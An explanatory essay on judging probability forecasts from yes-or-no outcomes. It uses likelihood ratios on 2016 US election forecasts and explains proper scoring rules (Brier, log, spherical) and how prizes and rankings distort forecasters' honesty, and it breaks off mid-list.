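# Judging probability forecasts from yes-or-no outcomes: proper scoring rules and the limits of inference

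## What one outcome can and cannot show about a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, usually given as a percentage, that a person or model assigns to an event before the outcome is known. Many professions depend on these forecasts, and meteorologists have the most daily practice in making them. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, mention oncologists who estimate a patient's chance of surviving without the disease advancing, banks whose regulators want to know how likely their loans are to default, engineers who assess whether a bridge or sewer will last, and lawyers deciding whether to settle.

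Someone who predicts a temperature of 18 degrees can later check the forecast with a thermometer. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, points out that a 70% chance of rain can't be checked this way, because we only see whether it rains and have no "probability-ometer" to measure the chance itself.

Four quantities need separate names. The *binary outcome*, y, is what happened: 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The *forecast*, q, is the probability that the forecaster reported beforehand. The forecaster's *credence* is their own degree of belief, which may differ from q. For example, a consultant who privately believes 60% may tell a client 70%, and scoring rules exist largely to discourage such misreporting. The *true probability*, p, is the probability of the event given a stated body of information, and nobody ever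 observes it. Here the outcome always becomes known eventually, but the true probability stays hidden. This differs from problems in which the outcome itself never becomes known, which Crane and Martin (2017) note are common in statistics in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*.

### What a true probability might be

Philosophers disagree about what p could refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three broad concepts: a physical feature of the world, the support that evidence lends to a claim, and a person's degree of confidence, or credence. p could refer to either of the first two. Philosophers have several accounts of physical probability, and the propensity and frequency views matter most here.

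On the propensity view, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes about it. This view suits atoms and, approximately, dice and roulette wheels. For an election or a heart attack, it is much harder to say where the tendency lies or how to check it. Spiegelhalter, in his Scientific American essay, regards the idea as practically unverifiable.

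The frequency view identifies probability with the share of similar cases in which the event occurs. If only actual cases count, a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair, and the same problem arises for a presidential election. Some frequentists therefore define probability as the limit the frequency would approach if the trial were repeated forever. Richard von Mises, who developed one such theory, accepted that the phrase "probability of death" had no meaning when applied to a single person. The frequency also depends on which cases count as similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a man's frequency of living to 80 differs depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers, or male non-smokers.

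On the evidential reading, probability depends on information. Alan Turing, writing on cryptography in 1941–42, took the probability of an event on certain evidence to be the proportion of cases in which one may expect it to happen given that evidence. Lai and colleagues use a related formal idea, an "actual but unknown" probability that is conditional on the history before the event. From here on, p has this evidential sense. If a coin has been tossed and hidden under a hand, p for heads is one half for a person who has not looked and 0 or 1 for a person who has.

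*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defines true probability as roughly the best forecast that anyone could now make from all available knowledge. It then raises the worry that in a predetermined world, every true probability might be 0 or 1 to someone who knew everything. Limiting the information to what people could have known beforehand avoids this problem, though it leaves some vagueness about what they could have known.

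Spiegelhalter thinks that, outside the quantum world and a few well-behaved devices such as shuffled cards, there is no true p for a forecast to estimate. He draws on the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, who said that probability does not exist. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, explains that de Finetti was rejecting only the idea of probability as an objective property of the world. De Finetti also showed how people who doubt that there is a true p can still use one. He proved that if a person's probability for a sequence of events does not depend on their order, that person must reason as if the events were independent and shared some unknown underlying chance. The theorem concerns sequences, so it does not establish a p for one election. But the argument about single outcomes requires only that p, whatever it is, can lie between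 0 and 1.

### Why one result leaves p open

Suppose a forecaster reports a 70% chance of rain, and it rains. The usual tool for judging what this shows about p, the probability of rain, is the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true. Here each possible value of p is a hypothesis, and its likelihood is p if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. The rain had probability 0.7 if p was 0.7 and only 0.01 if p was 0.01, but it was possible in both cases. Because rain and dry weather are both possible for every p strictly between 0 and 1, a single day can't rule out any of those values. It can refute only a forecast of exactly 1, if the day is dry, or exactly 0, if it rains.

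The probability that best fits a single outcome is always 0 or 1, even for a fair coin. After rain, the likelihood rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. After a dry day, it peaks at p = 0. Lai and colleagues call the outcome y the obvious estimate of p, and it is right on average, since the outcomes of many events with p = 0.7 average about 0.7. But for any one of those events, it is off by 0.3 or 0.7. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), and replacing p with y always gives 0, an estimate that Lai and colleagues describe as overly optimistic.

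The statistician Richard Royall discussed the same absurdity using a pack of cards, in a passage that Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) takes up. Suppose the top card of a shuffled pack is the ace of diamonds. An ordinary pack gives that card a probability of 1/52, while a trick pack of 52 aces of diamonds gives it a probability of 1. The trick pack therefore has 52 times the likelihood of the ordinary one, and the same would be true of some trick pack whatever card came up. Naming the trick pack before the draw does not change the ratio. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) reaches the same conclusion using a pack of tens of diamonds, though it admits that the result feels disturbing.

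Royall accepted the 52 to 1 ratio and attributed the discomfort to confusing evidence with belief. The card is strong evidence for that trick pack over the ordinary one, but not strong enough to overcome how implausible such packs are. A numerical example supports his view. Suppose that one pack in a thousand is a trick pack and that all 52 kinds are equally common. Seeing the ace of diamonds makes the ace-of-diamonds pack 52 times as probable and rules out the other 51 kinds, so the total probability of a trick pack stays at one in a thousand.

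Someone who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, and then sees the event happen once, should expect it the next time with probability 2/3. This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (N + 1)/(N + 2) after N occurrences in a row. The expectation has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, but p remains almost as uncertain as before, with 95% of the probability still lying between about 0.16 and 0.99. The calculation also assumes that the event can happen again, which is not always the case.

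### What one result does give

One outcome cannot determine p, but it can support one stated value over another. Under the law of likelihood, data support the hypothesis that gave them the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) traces the law's name to Ian Hacking. For two forecasts q₁ and q₂ of the same event, the ratio is q₁/q₂ if the event happens and (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂) if it does not. Royall proposed treating a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence, with 32 as the benchmark for strong evidence.

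The law compares only values of one parameter within one statistical model, as *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015) stresses. It can therefore compare two probabilities for the same event, but not the polls, weights and simulations that forecasters used to derive them.

The US presidential election of 8 November 2016 is a good case because the forecasters disagreed so much and published in advance. FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's site, ended with Hillary Clinton at 71.4% and Donald Trump at 28.6%, according to The Independent's *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*; Chance's *Epic Fail?*, in the American Statistical Association's magazine, has the same 28.6%. In HuffPost's *It's Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016) Clinton's chance stood at 98.2%. Trump won. In round figures, then, FiveThirtyEight had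 given 0.29 to what happened and its rival 0.02, a likelihood ratio of about 14 to 1. The unrounded figures, 0.286 and 0.018, make it nearly 16 to 1. (Rounding matters a good deal this close to zero.)

Among other forecasts, the New York Times (2016) gave Clinton an 85% chance of winning. The political scientist Drew Linzer recalled in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* that he had given Trump around a 12% chance. Crane and Martin list the Princeton Election Consortium at 99% for Clinton. The last column below gives the largest ratio that any rival forecast, even a perfectly confident one, could have achieved against each forecast.

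| Forecaster | Probability given to Trump's win | Likelihood ratio against the 98.2% forecast | Largest possible ratio against this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 28.6% | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| The New York Times | 15% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Votamatic | about 12% | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| HuffPost | 1.8% | 1 | 56 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 0.6 | 100 |

By Royall's benchmarks, the result is fairly strong evidence for 71% over 98%. It favors 71% over 85% by only about 2 to 1. How much it should change a reader's view depends on what the reader believed beforehand. A reader who thought 71% and 98% equally credible, and considered no other values, would now give 71% a probability of about 93%. A reader who had thought 98% twenty times as credible as 71% would still favor 98%, by 20 to 14.

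Suppose a forecaster had given Clinton a 1% chance, which none of these outlets did. That forecast would have given the actual result a probability of 0.99, about 3.5 times what FiveThirtyEight gave it and 55 times what the 98.2% forecast did. This would not justify concluding that Clinton's true probability was 1%. She led in the polls, and a forecaster who knew that would have needed a very good reason to give her so little chance. The 1% forecast does well because the comparison favours whichever forecast gave the highest probability to what happened, and a 0% forecast would have done better still. Quanta Magazine (2016) in effect endorsed such a forecast the morning after the election, when it declared that only Trump had forecast the result correctly.

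Critics of the law of likelihood object that some hypothesis fitted to the result will always have a higher likelihood than the true one. This objection is serious when the hypothesis is chosen after the outcome is known. It has much less force when comparing two forecasts published beforehand, because either could have come out ahead. Had Clinton won, the evidence would have favored the 98.2% forecast, though only by 1.4 to 1. This means that even if the true probability of a Clinton win had been exactly 71.4%, there would have been a 71.4% chance that the evidence favored the wrong forecast.

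### "Wrong" and "right"

After the vote, Linzer wrote in Votamatic, "My forecast was wrong." That was inaccurate, because he had given Clinton an 88% probability of winning, which allows for a Trump victory. Only the sentence "Clinton will win" was wrong. Crane and Martin distinguish a probability from a prediction, which is what someone reads into the number. Silver's wording grew firmer as his probability of a Clinton win fell. In October, at about 83%, he wrote that she would "probably" be the next president, and on election day, at about 72%, that she would "most likely" win. Crane and Martin observe that he did not have to pick a winner and that "too close to call" would have been a reasonable reading.

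Simply Statistics' blog post *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) reached the opposite verdict and praised Silver for getting it right again. Its claim that FiveThirtyEight did much better than other forecasters is sound on the likelihoods above, but saying that FiveThirtyEight got it right is a stronger claim. Trump's victory is compatible with a true probability of 71% for Clinton, but it is also quite compatible with 85%, and it fits 50% better than 71% and 30% better still. FiveThirtyEight's forecast was closer to the result than its rivals' forecasts were, but the result cannot show whether it was close to p.

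Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT told *The New York Times*, in remarks that Crane and Martin quote, that a 70% chance of something happening leaves a 30% chance that it won't, and that the election was no real shock to statistics. This defense is correct, but on its own it would also excuse the 98% forecast and every other forecast short of certainty. As the table shows, a result that had a 1.8% chance under a forecast is far stronger evidence against that forecast than one that had a 28.6% chance.

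A rougher but respectable sense of "wrong" goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, and Crane and Martin build their own proposal on it. In this approach, only very small probabilities have practical meaning, and giving an event such a probability counts as predicting that it will not happen. With a cut-off of 5%, the 98.2% forecast predicted a Clinton victory and failed, while the forecasts of 71%, 85% and 88% predicted nothing and so could not fail. The cut-off is a convention, though, and even a flawless forecaster will sometimes be counted as wrong, because one in fifty of the events given a 2% probability will happen.

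The way the 98% forecast was produced is a better reason to fault it than Clinton's loss. The figure was the share of 10 million simulated elections that Clinton won, as HuffPost explained a few days before the vote. Running that many simulations gives a very precise estimate of the probability a model implies, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. Natalie Jackson, who built the model, later explained for the Center for Politics what she thought had gone wrong. She had chosen not to add sources of error that she considered subjective. The main allowance for uncertainty depended on the number of days left, so it shrank as the election approached, and Clinton's chance rose from 84% in early October to 98% even while some polls showed the race tightening. Anyone who knew the model's design could have raised that objection before the election.

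## Choosing a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best-known one came from the US Weather Bureau, after meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often find it easier to predict how a forecast will affect their score than to predict the weather, so they may forecast something other than what they expect to happen. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this, and he thought that probability forecasts made one possible.

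The property he wanted is now called propriety. Suppose a forecaster uses their own credence to work out the expected score of every report they could make. A rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the credence itself, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), John McCarthy was the first to state this condition clearly, in 1956. The formulas below follow most recent work in treating a score as a penalty, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004; journal version 2007) treats it as a reward, so its formulas have the opposite sign.

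### Why absolute error fails

Penalizing a forecast by its distance from the outcome, |q − y|, can reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70% gets a penalty of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, so their expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If they report 100% instead, the penalty is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, so their expected penalty falls to 0.30, a reduction of more than a quarter.

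This forecaster's expected penalty for reporting q is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, generalizes the point: under absolute error, a forecaster should report 1 if their credence is above one half and 0 if it is below.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an odder example, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone who gives each color a probability of 1/3 is off by 2/3 on the color drawn and by 1/3 on each of the other two, for a total error of 4/3. Someone who gives all three colors a probability of 0 is off by 1 on the color drawn and by 0 on the others, for a total of 1. The second set of beliefs is incoherent, because one of the balls has to come out, but it scores better whichever ball is drawn. Levinstein shows that straight-line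 distance, the square root of the summed squared errors, also encourages exaggeration.

### The Brier score

Squaring the error without taking the root afterwards solves the problem. The Brier score of a forecast is (q − y)². If the event has probability p, the penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

E(q − y)² = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

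The first term, p(1 − p), is the irreducible loss, which does not depend on q. The second, (q − p)², is the excess loss. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The algebra is the same whether p is the true probability or the forecaster's credence. Small distortions add little to the expected loss. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.22 by reporting 0.6 or 0.8, and 0.30 by reporting 1.

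Brier illustrated his score with ten forecasts, made for occasions on which it rained three times. His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the score defined above. The forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 20% every time scores 0.44. Halving these gives 0.21 and 0.22, which match the identity, since 0.3 × 0.7 is 0.21 and being off by 0.1 adds 0.01. Separating the two terms is harder in a real record, where p varies and nobody knows it. Brier expected that a little experience would convince forecasters they could not beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones.

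### The log score

The log score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 70% costs 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. The expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which splits into two parts just as the Brier score does:

[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first bracket is the Shannon entropy of the event, which is the log score's irreducible loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Dawid and Musio (2014) explain in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* that the log score is proper because this divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p.

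The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. To prove this, note that ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. The negative of the divergence is p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Applying the inequality to each logarithm shows that this sum is at most (q − p) + (p − q), which is zero. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 therefore has an expected loss of 0.61 if they report 0.7 and 0.76 if they report 0.9. If they report 1, their expected loss is infinite.

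The difference between two forecasters' log scores on the same event is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. For the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight's log score was 1.25 and HuffPost's was 4.02. The difference, 2.77, is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, nearly 16 to 1.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, also interprets the log score in terms of money. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on a coin that a gambler knows will land heads 70% of the time. The gambler's money grows fastest over many tosses with Kelly betting, which means staking a fraction 2p − 1 of it on heads each time, where p is the probability of heads. Here that fraction is 40%. The logarithm of the gambler's bank then rises by an average of 0.082 per toss, which equals the difference between the bookmaker's expected log score of 0.693 and the gambler's 0.611. A gambler who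 stakes everything on heads every time will eventually go bankrupt, which is equivalent to an infinite log score.

### Honesty and accuracy

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting gives forecasters the best score they can expect given their own beliefs. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 90% in each of many events whose true probability is 70%. Under the Brier score they will report 90%, expecting to lose 0.09 per event. They will actually lose an average of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time. The rule has worked as intended, since the forecaster has revealed their real opinion, even though that opinion is inaccurate. They would have scored better by reporting 70%, but their beliefs gave them no reason to expect that.

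The same identity does favor accuracy when the expectation uses the true probability. In *Proper Scoring Rules*, Alice and Babur forecast a long series of independent events that all have probability p. Alice's credence is p and Babur's is different, so in the long run Alice will have the better average score under any strictly proper rule. Given enough events, a scoring rule can thus show that Alice knows more than Babur, but it can't give Babur her knowledge.

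Propriety also assumes that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. A prize for finishing first, for example, can make misreporting worthwhile even if the scoring rule is strictly proper.

### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many proper rules, and all of them come from one construction, which McCarthy described in 1956 and Leonard Savage developed in 1971. The construction is easiest to follow on a graph with the event's probability p along the bottom and the expected score up the side. Any fixed report q appears as a straight line, because its expected score is p times its score if the event happens plus (1 − p) times its score if it doesn't. The line runs from the score for a non-event at p = 0 to the score for an event at p = 1.

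Now let H(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports p. If the rule is proper, no other report's line passes below H(p) at that point, so the curve H is the lower edge of the family of lines. The lower edge of a family of straight lines is always concave, meaning it bends like an arch, and each report's line touches H at the point where p equals the report.

The construction also runs in the other direction. Anyone who wants a proper rule can draw an arch H, draw the tangent to it at q, and read off the heights of that tangent at the two ends of the graph:

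- score if the event happens = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)
- score if it does not = H(q) − qH′(q)

Here H′ is the slope of the arch. No tangent to an arch goes below it, so no report has a better expected score than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if the arch has no straight stretches, since all reports along a straight stretch would share one tangent and receive the same scores.

For the Brier score, the arch is p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 its height is 0.21 and its slope is −0.4, so the tangent there reaches 0.09 at p = 1 and 0.49 at p = 0, which are the squared errors of a 70% forecast. Absolute error fails this test. Its lowest lines, for reports of 0 and 1, form a tent that peaks at p = 0.5. The line for a report of 0.7 touches the tent only at the peak and lies above it at p = 0.7.

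Gneiting and Raftery work with rewards, so their curve is convex and its tangents lie below it. Savage had called his own account "figurative", and they supplied a rigorous one. Infinite scores need extra care, because the arch for the log score is vertical at both ends. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, derives the properties of linear functions that may take infinite values and applies them to this characterization.

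The arch shape also means that useful information improves a forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster who could say only 50% every day finds a clue that splits the days equally into those with a 20% chance and those with an 80% chance. Their expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.16. MacKay says the curve has to bend this way because a forecaster should always benefit from information that refines their estimate.

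### A proper rule as a mixture of decisions

The statistician Mark Schervish found a second description, in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), that makes it easier to see what each rule values. Take a farmer whose crop will lose 1 unit of value if frost strikes it unprotected, and who can protect it at a cost of t. The farmer should do so if the probability of frost is above t. A farmer who relies on a forecast q can go wrong in two ways:

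- If q is below t and frost comes, the farmer loses 1 when protection would have cost t, so the mistake costs 1 − t.
- If q is above t and no frost comes, the farmer has wasted t.

These costs form a proper scoring rule, because acting on the true probability minimizes the farmer's expected cost. The rule is not strictly proper, because if t is 10%, forecasts of 11% and 90% lead to the same action and get the same score.

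Schervish proved that, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule is a weighted sum of these simple rules over all thresholds t between 0 and 1. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds gets some weight. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2, while the log score gives threshold t the weight 1/[t(1 − t)]. For example, if no frost comes after a forecast of q, every farmer with a threshold below q has wasted t, and the integral of 2t from 0 to q is q², the Brier score for that forecast.

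*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof for smooth rules. If a rule is proper, a forecaster with credence t gains nothing by moving the report slightly away from t. So t times the rate at which the event score changes, plus (1 − t) times the rate at which the non-event score changes, must be zero. This means t determines the ratio of the two rates, which leaves one function free to vary, the weight. The weight also measures how sharply Savage's arch bends at t.

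The same proof gives a formula for the excess loss. Each threshold between q and p contributes its weight times its distance from p. All other thresholds contribute nothing, because there the forecast leads to the same action as the true probability would.

Frost protection is only one example. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) constructs a proper scoring rule from any decision problem. The score is the loss, once the outcome is known, from taking the action that would be best if the forecast were correct.

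Philosophers who value accurate beliefs purely for their own sake have had trouble explaining why only proper measures of accuracy should count, when absolute error seems so natural. Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to give a practical answer. A person who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face can value a credence by averaging over the good and bad choices it might lead to, and that average is a proper scoring rule.

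The theorem can also be used to evaluate computer models whose probabilities are hidden. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) pick a random threshold for each event and ask only whether the model's probability is above it. With the right weights, the answers give an unbiased estimate of the average Brier or log score. For the Brier score, the random threshold adds a variance of at most 1/3 per event. For the log score, the added variance has no upper limit, and is about 78 if an event happens after the model gave it a 1% probability.

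### How the Brier, log and spherical rules differ

A third classic rule, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the outcome that occurred by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a penalty. The table shows each rule's penalty for a single outcome.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
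| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The useful comparison is between rows in the same column, because multiplying a rule by a positive constant changes the size of its scores but leaves it proper. Under the Brier and spherical scores, a forecaster who gave 0.1% to something that happened does barely worse than one who gave it 1%. Under the log score the difference is 2.30, the same as the difference between giving it 10% and giving it 100%.

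MacKay compares the rules by how heavily they penalize a small error at different true probabilities, which is the same as comparing Schervish's weights. The Brier score penalizes an error of one percentage point equally everywhere. The log score penalizes that error about 25 times as heavily at 1% as at 50%, while the spherical score penalizes it only about a third as heavily at 1% as at 50%. MacKay suggests that the spherical score might suit finely balanced cases, such as telling slightly biased coins apart.

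The log score's most controversial feature is that one event that happens after a forecast of 0% gives the forecaster an infinitely bad average score, however good the rest of the record is. This is defensible if the forecast meant that the event was impossible, but less so if the forecaster rounded 0.3% down or a clerk recorded the outcome wrongly. Dawid and Musio note a related weakness when statisticians use the log score to fit models, which is that a single contaminated observation can have an unlimited effect on the estimate. The Brier score typically avoids this problem. Forecasters can protect themselves by never reporting exactly 0 or 1, a policy called Cromwell's rule.

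All three rules treat an event and its absence symmetrically, but a proper rule doesn't have to. For earthquakes and other rare disasters, MacKay describes a rule whose penalty is q − y ln q. If the correct forecast is usually below one in a million, a forecaster who gives it receives almost no penalty in quiet periods. Raising the forecast to one in ten adds about a tenth of a unit to the penalty each time. If an earthquake strikes, the further penalty is ln 10, or 2.3, for a forecast of one in ten, and ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, for a forecast of one in a million. In Schervish's terms, the weight on threshold t is 1/t, which is very large near 0 and falls to 1 at t = 1.

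### When proper rules disagree

A forecaster who always reports the true probability has the best expected score under every proper rule. No real forecaster does this, and different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters in different orders.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. Forecaster A gives it 0.01% and forecaster B gives it 5%. The table shows their expected excess losses.

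| Rule | A, who says 0.01% | B, who says 5% | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | A |
| Spherical | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | A |
| Log | 0.036 | 0.025 | B |
| MacKay's earthquake rule | 0.036 | 0.024 | B |

More data won't make the two scores agree on which forecaster is better, because it only brings each average closer to its expected value. After a million such events, about 10,000 of which would have happened, A's average Brier score would be better than B's by about 0.0015, but B's average log score would be better than A's by about 0.011. Waghmare and Ziegel describe such disagreements as unsurprising and unavoidable.

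The Brier and log scores disagree because they weight Schervish's thresholds differently. A's forecast leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.01% and 1%, and B's at thresholds between 1% and 5%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it favors A, whose range is about a quarter as wide as B's. The log score gives a threshold of 0.1% about 30 times the weight of a threshold of 3%, which is enough to make it favor B.

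A farmer who can protect a crop for 0.1% of its value should do so when the chance of frost is 1%. B's forecast would lead the farmer to protect the crop, but A's would not, and the farmer would lose an extra 0.9% of its value on average. If protection costs 3% of the crop's value, the farmer should not buy it. A's forecast would lead to that choice, but a farmer who followed B's would buy protection and waste an average of 2% each time. If protection costs 10%, both forecasts lead to the correct decision. So neither forecaster is better for everyone, and no scoring rule could show that one of them is.

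This reversal can happen only when the two forecasters err in opposite directions. If B had said 0.5%, B's forecast would have been between A's and the truth, and A would have misled a farmer at every threshold where B did. No proper rule would then give A the better expected score. Over many events with different true probabilities, though, forecasters will usually err in both directions, so if their scores are close under one rule, another rule may well rank them differently.

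### Fitting the rule to the decisions or fixing a standard

Since every proper rule implies weights on decisions, it makes sense to choose the weights deliberately. Levinstein argues that the right rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face, and that any proper rule could be right for someone. The Brier score gives thresholds below 1% only a hundredth of its total weight. That seems reasonable for elections but not for dam failures, where nearly all the decisions may have thresholds below 1%.

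A closely fitted rule does not reward distinctions between probabilities outside its range. If a hospital always acts at a probability of 10%, a rule with all its weight there gives a forecaster no reason to distinguish 11% from 90%. This becomes a problem if a new treatment moves the threshold to 40%. The hospital could avoid it by adding a proper rule weighted near 10% to the Brier score. Adding any proper rule to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper rule, so forecasters would still have a reason to report honest probabilities far from 10%.

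Some recent research on decision-aware scoring follows this pattern. In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) objects that the Brier score can rank a wrong classification above a right one when there are three or more possible outcomes. Suppose a forecast gives three classes probabilities of 51%, 49% and 0%, and the second class occurs. The forecast favored the wrong class, yet its Brier score, summed over the classes, is 0.520. A nearly even forecast that just favors the right class can score 0.653, which is worse. In 2025, Ahmadian and colleagues had added a fixed penalty for wrong classifications to guarantee that every right classification beats every wrong one.

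Ahmadian's new paper calculates how small the penalty can be. For the Brier score with c classes, any penalty above 1/2 − 1/c is enough. The earlier penalty was four times this limit with three classes and about twice the limit with twenty. The penalized rules remain strictly proper, provided a fixed order breaks ties between classes.

For yes-or-no events the limit is zero, so no penalty is necessary, because a forecast on the right side of 50% always has a Brier score below 0.25 and one on the wrong side has a score above it. Adding a penalty anyway would put extra weight on the 50% threshold.

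The evidence that such penalties help in practice is weak. Ahmadian used them during training to decide which version of a classifier to keep. With ten classes, larger penalties accompanied better classification, but the differences could not be distinguished from noise, and the pattern did not appear with 47 classes. It is also doubtful that a good probability score should have this property. The 51–49–0 forecast correctly ruled out the third class and was nearly undecided between the other two, so it was arguably more informative than a nearly even spread that happened to favor the correct class. The penalty makes sense only for someone who will act on the favored class and ignore the probabilities.

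Ahmadian also describes work by Shahroudi and colleagues (2025), who train a neural network to choose the weights of a proper rule so that better scores correspond to better downstream decisions. They study continuous quantities, but their aim is the one Levinstein defends. The method requires a record of what the decisions were worth, which public forecasters rarely have.

A standard rule has advantages when many people will use the forecasts. Farmers, airlines and wedding planners all use the published chance of rain, but they act on it at different thresholds, so a rule tailored to one of them would misstate the forecast's value to the others. Standard rules also let outsiders check a result. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two large public forecasting platforms that use standard rules, Good Judgment Open with the Brier score and Metaculus with the log score.

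Robert Winkler made a more theoretical argument for the log score. He showed that using a payoff to keep a forecaster honest conflicts with using it to evaluate the forecaster, unless the payoff function is logarithmic. But a farmer with one known threshold still has little reason to prefer the log score, because it mostly reflects decisions the farmer will never face.

Evaluators should choose a scoring rule before the outcomes are known. Someone who had seen the results for A and B could make either one win by choosing between two respectable, strictly proper rules. An evaluator who knows which decisions are at stake can publish a rule fitted to them in advance, with the reasons for its weights. Otherwise, the Brier score and the log score are both reasonable defaults, but for rare events the choice between them can decide who wins.

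## Paying, ranking and training forecasters without making honesty costly

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best strategy for a forecaster who cares only about the expected score and cannot change the event by forecasting it. McCarthy explicitly stated the second condition in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, but most later work assumes it without stating it.

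Even a small outside incentive can substantially distort a forecast. Suppose a client pays a consultant $100 minus $100 times their Brier score. The consultant also expects to gain 20 cents for every percentage point they add to the forecast, because optimistic forecasts help win the next contract. A consultant who believes the probability is 60% does best by reporting 70%. To cut the exaggeration to one percentage point, the client would have to multiply the scored payment by ten.

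### Prizes for rank and for passing a threshold

MacKay describes the football prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at York has run for many years. In 2010 he was leading with a few games to go, and his head of department was second. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, and noticed that they were almost exactly the bookmakers'. His head of department had been copying the bookmakers, so MacKay was nearly duplicating his rival's forecasts. This made it hard for his rival to overtake him, and MacKay won by 0.002.

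Players just behind the leader have the opposite incentive. Someone who thinks a team has a 55% chance may report 100%, since an honest forecast will probably leave them in second or third place. The department later switched to the log score, and some players who wrongly reported 100% near the end finished with an infinite penalty. The log score doesn't remove the incentive, because for a player who cares only about winning, an infinite penalty is no worse than a narrow defeat.

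MacKay's remedy of collecting every forecast before the first match stops players from reacting to the standings, but not from gambling. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters with credences of 80% and 90% in an event, where the better score wins the prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

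This also happens in real contests. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, said afterwards that he had modeled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A bonus for passing a threshold causes similar trouble, and the direction of the distortion depends on where the threshold lies. Take a forecaster with a 70% credence in rain:

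- If the bonus requires a Brier score below 0.05, an honest report can never earn it, because it scores 0.09 at best. A report of 80% scores 0.04 if it rains, so it has a 70% chance of earning the bonus.
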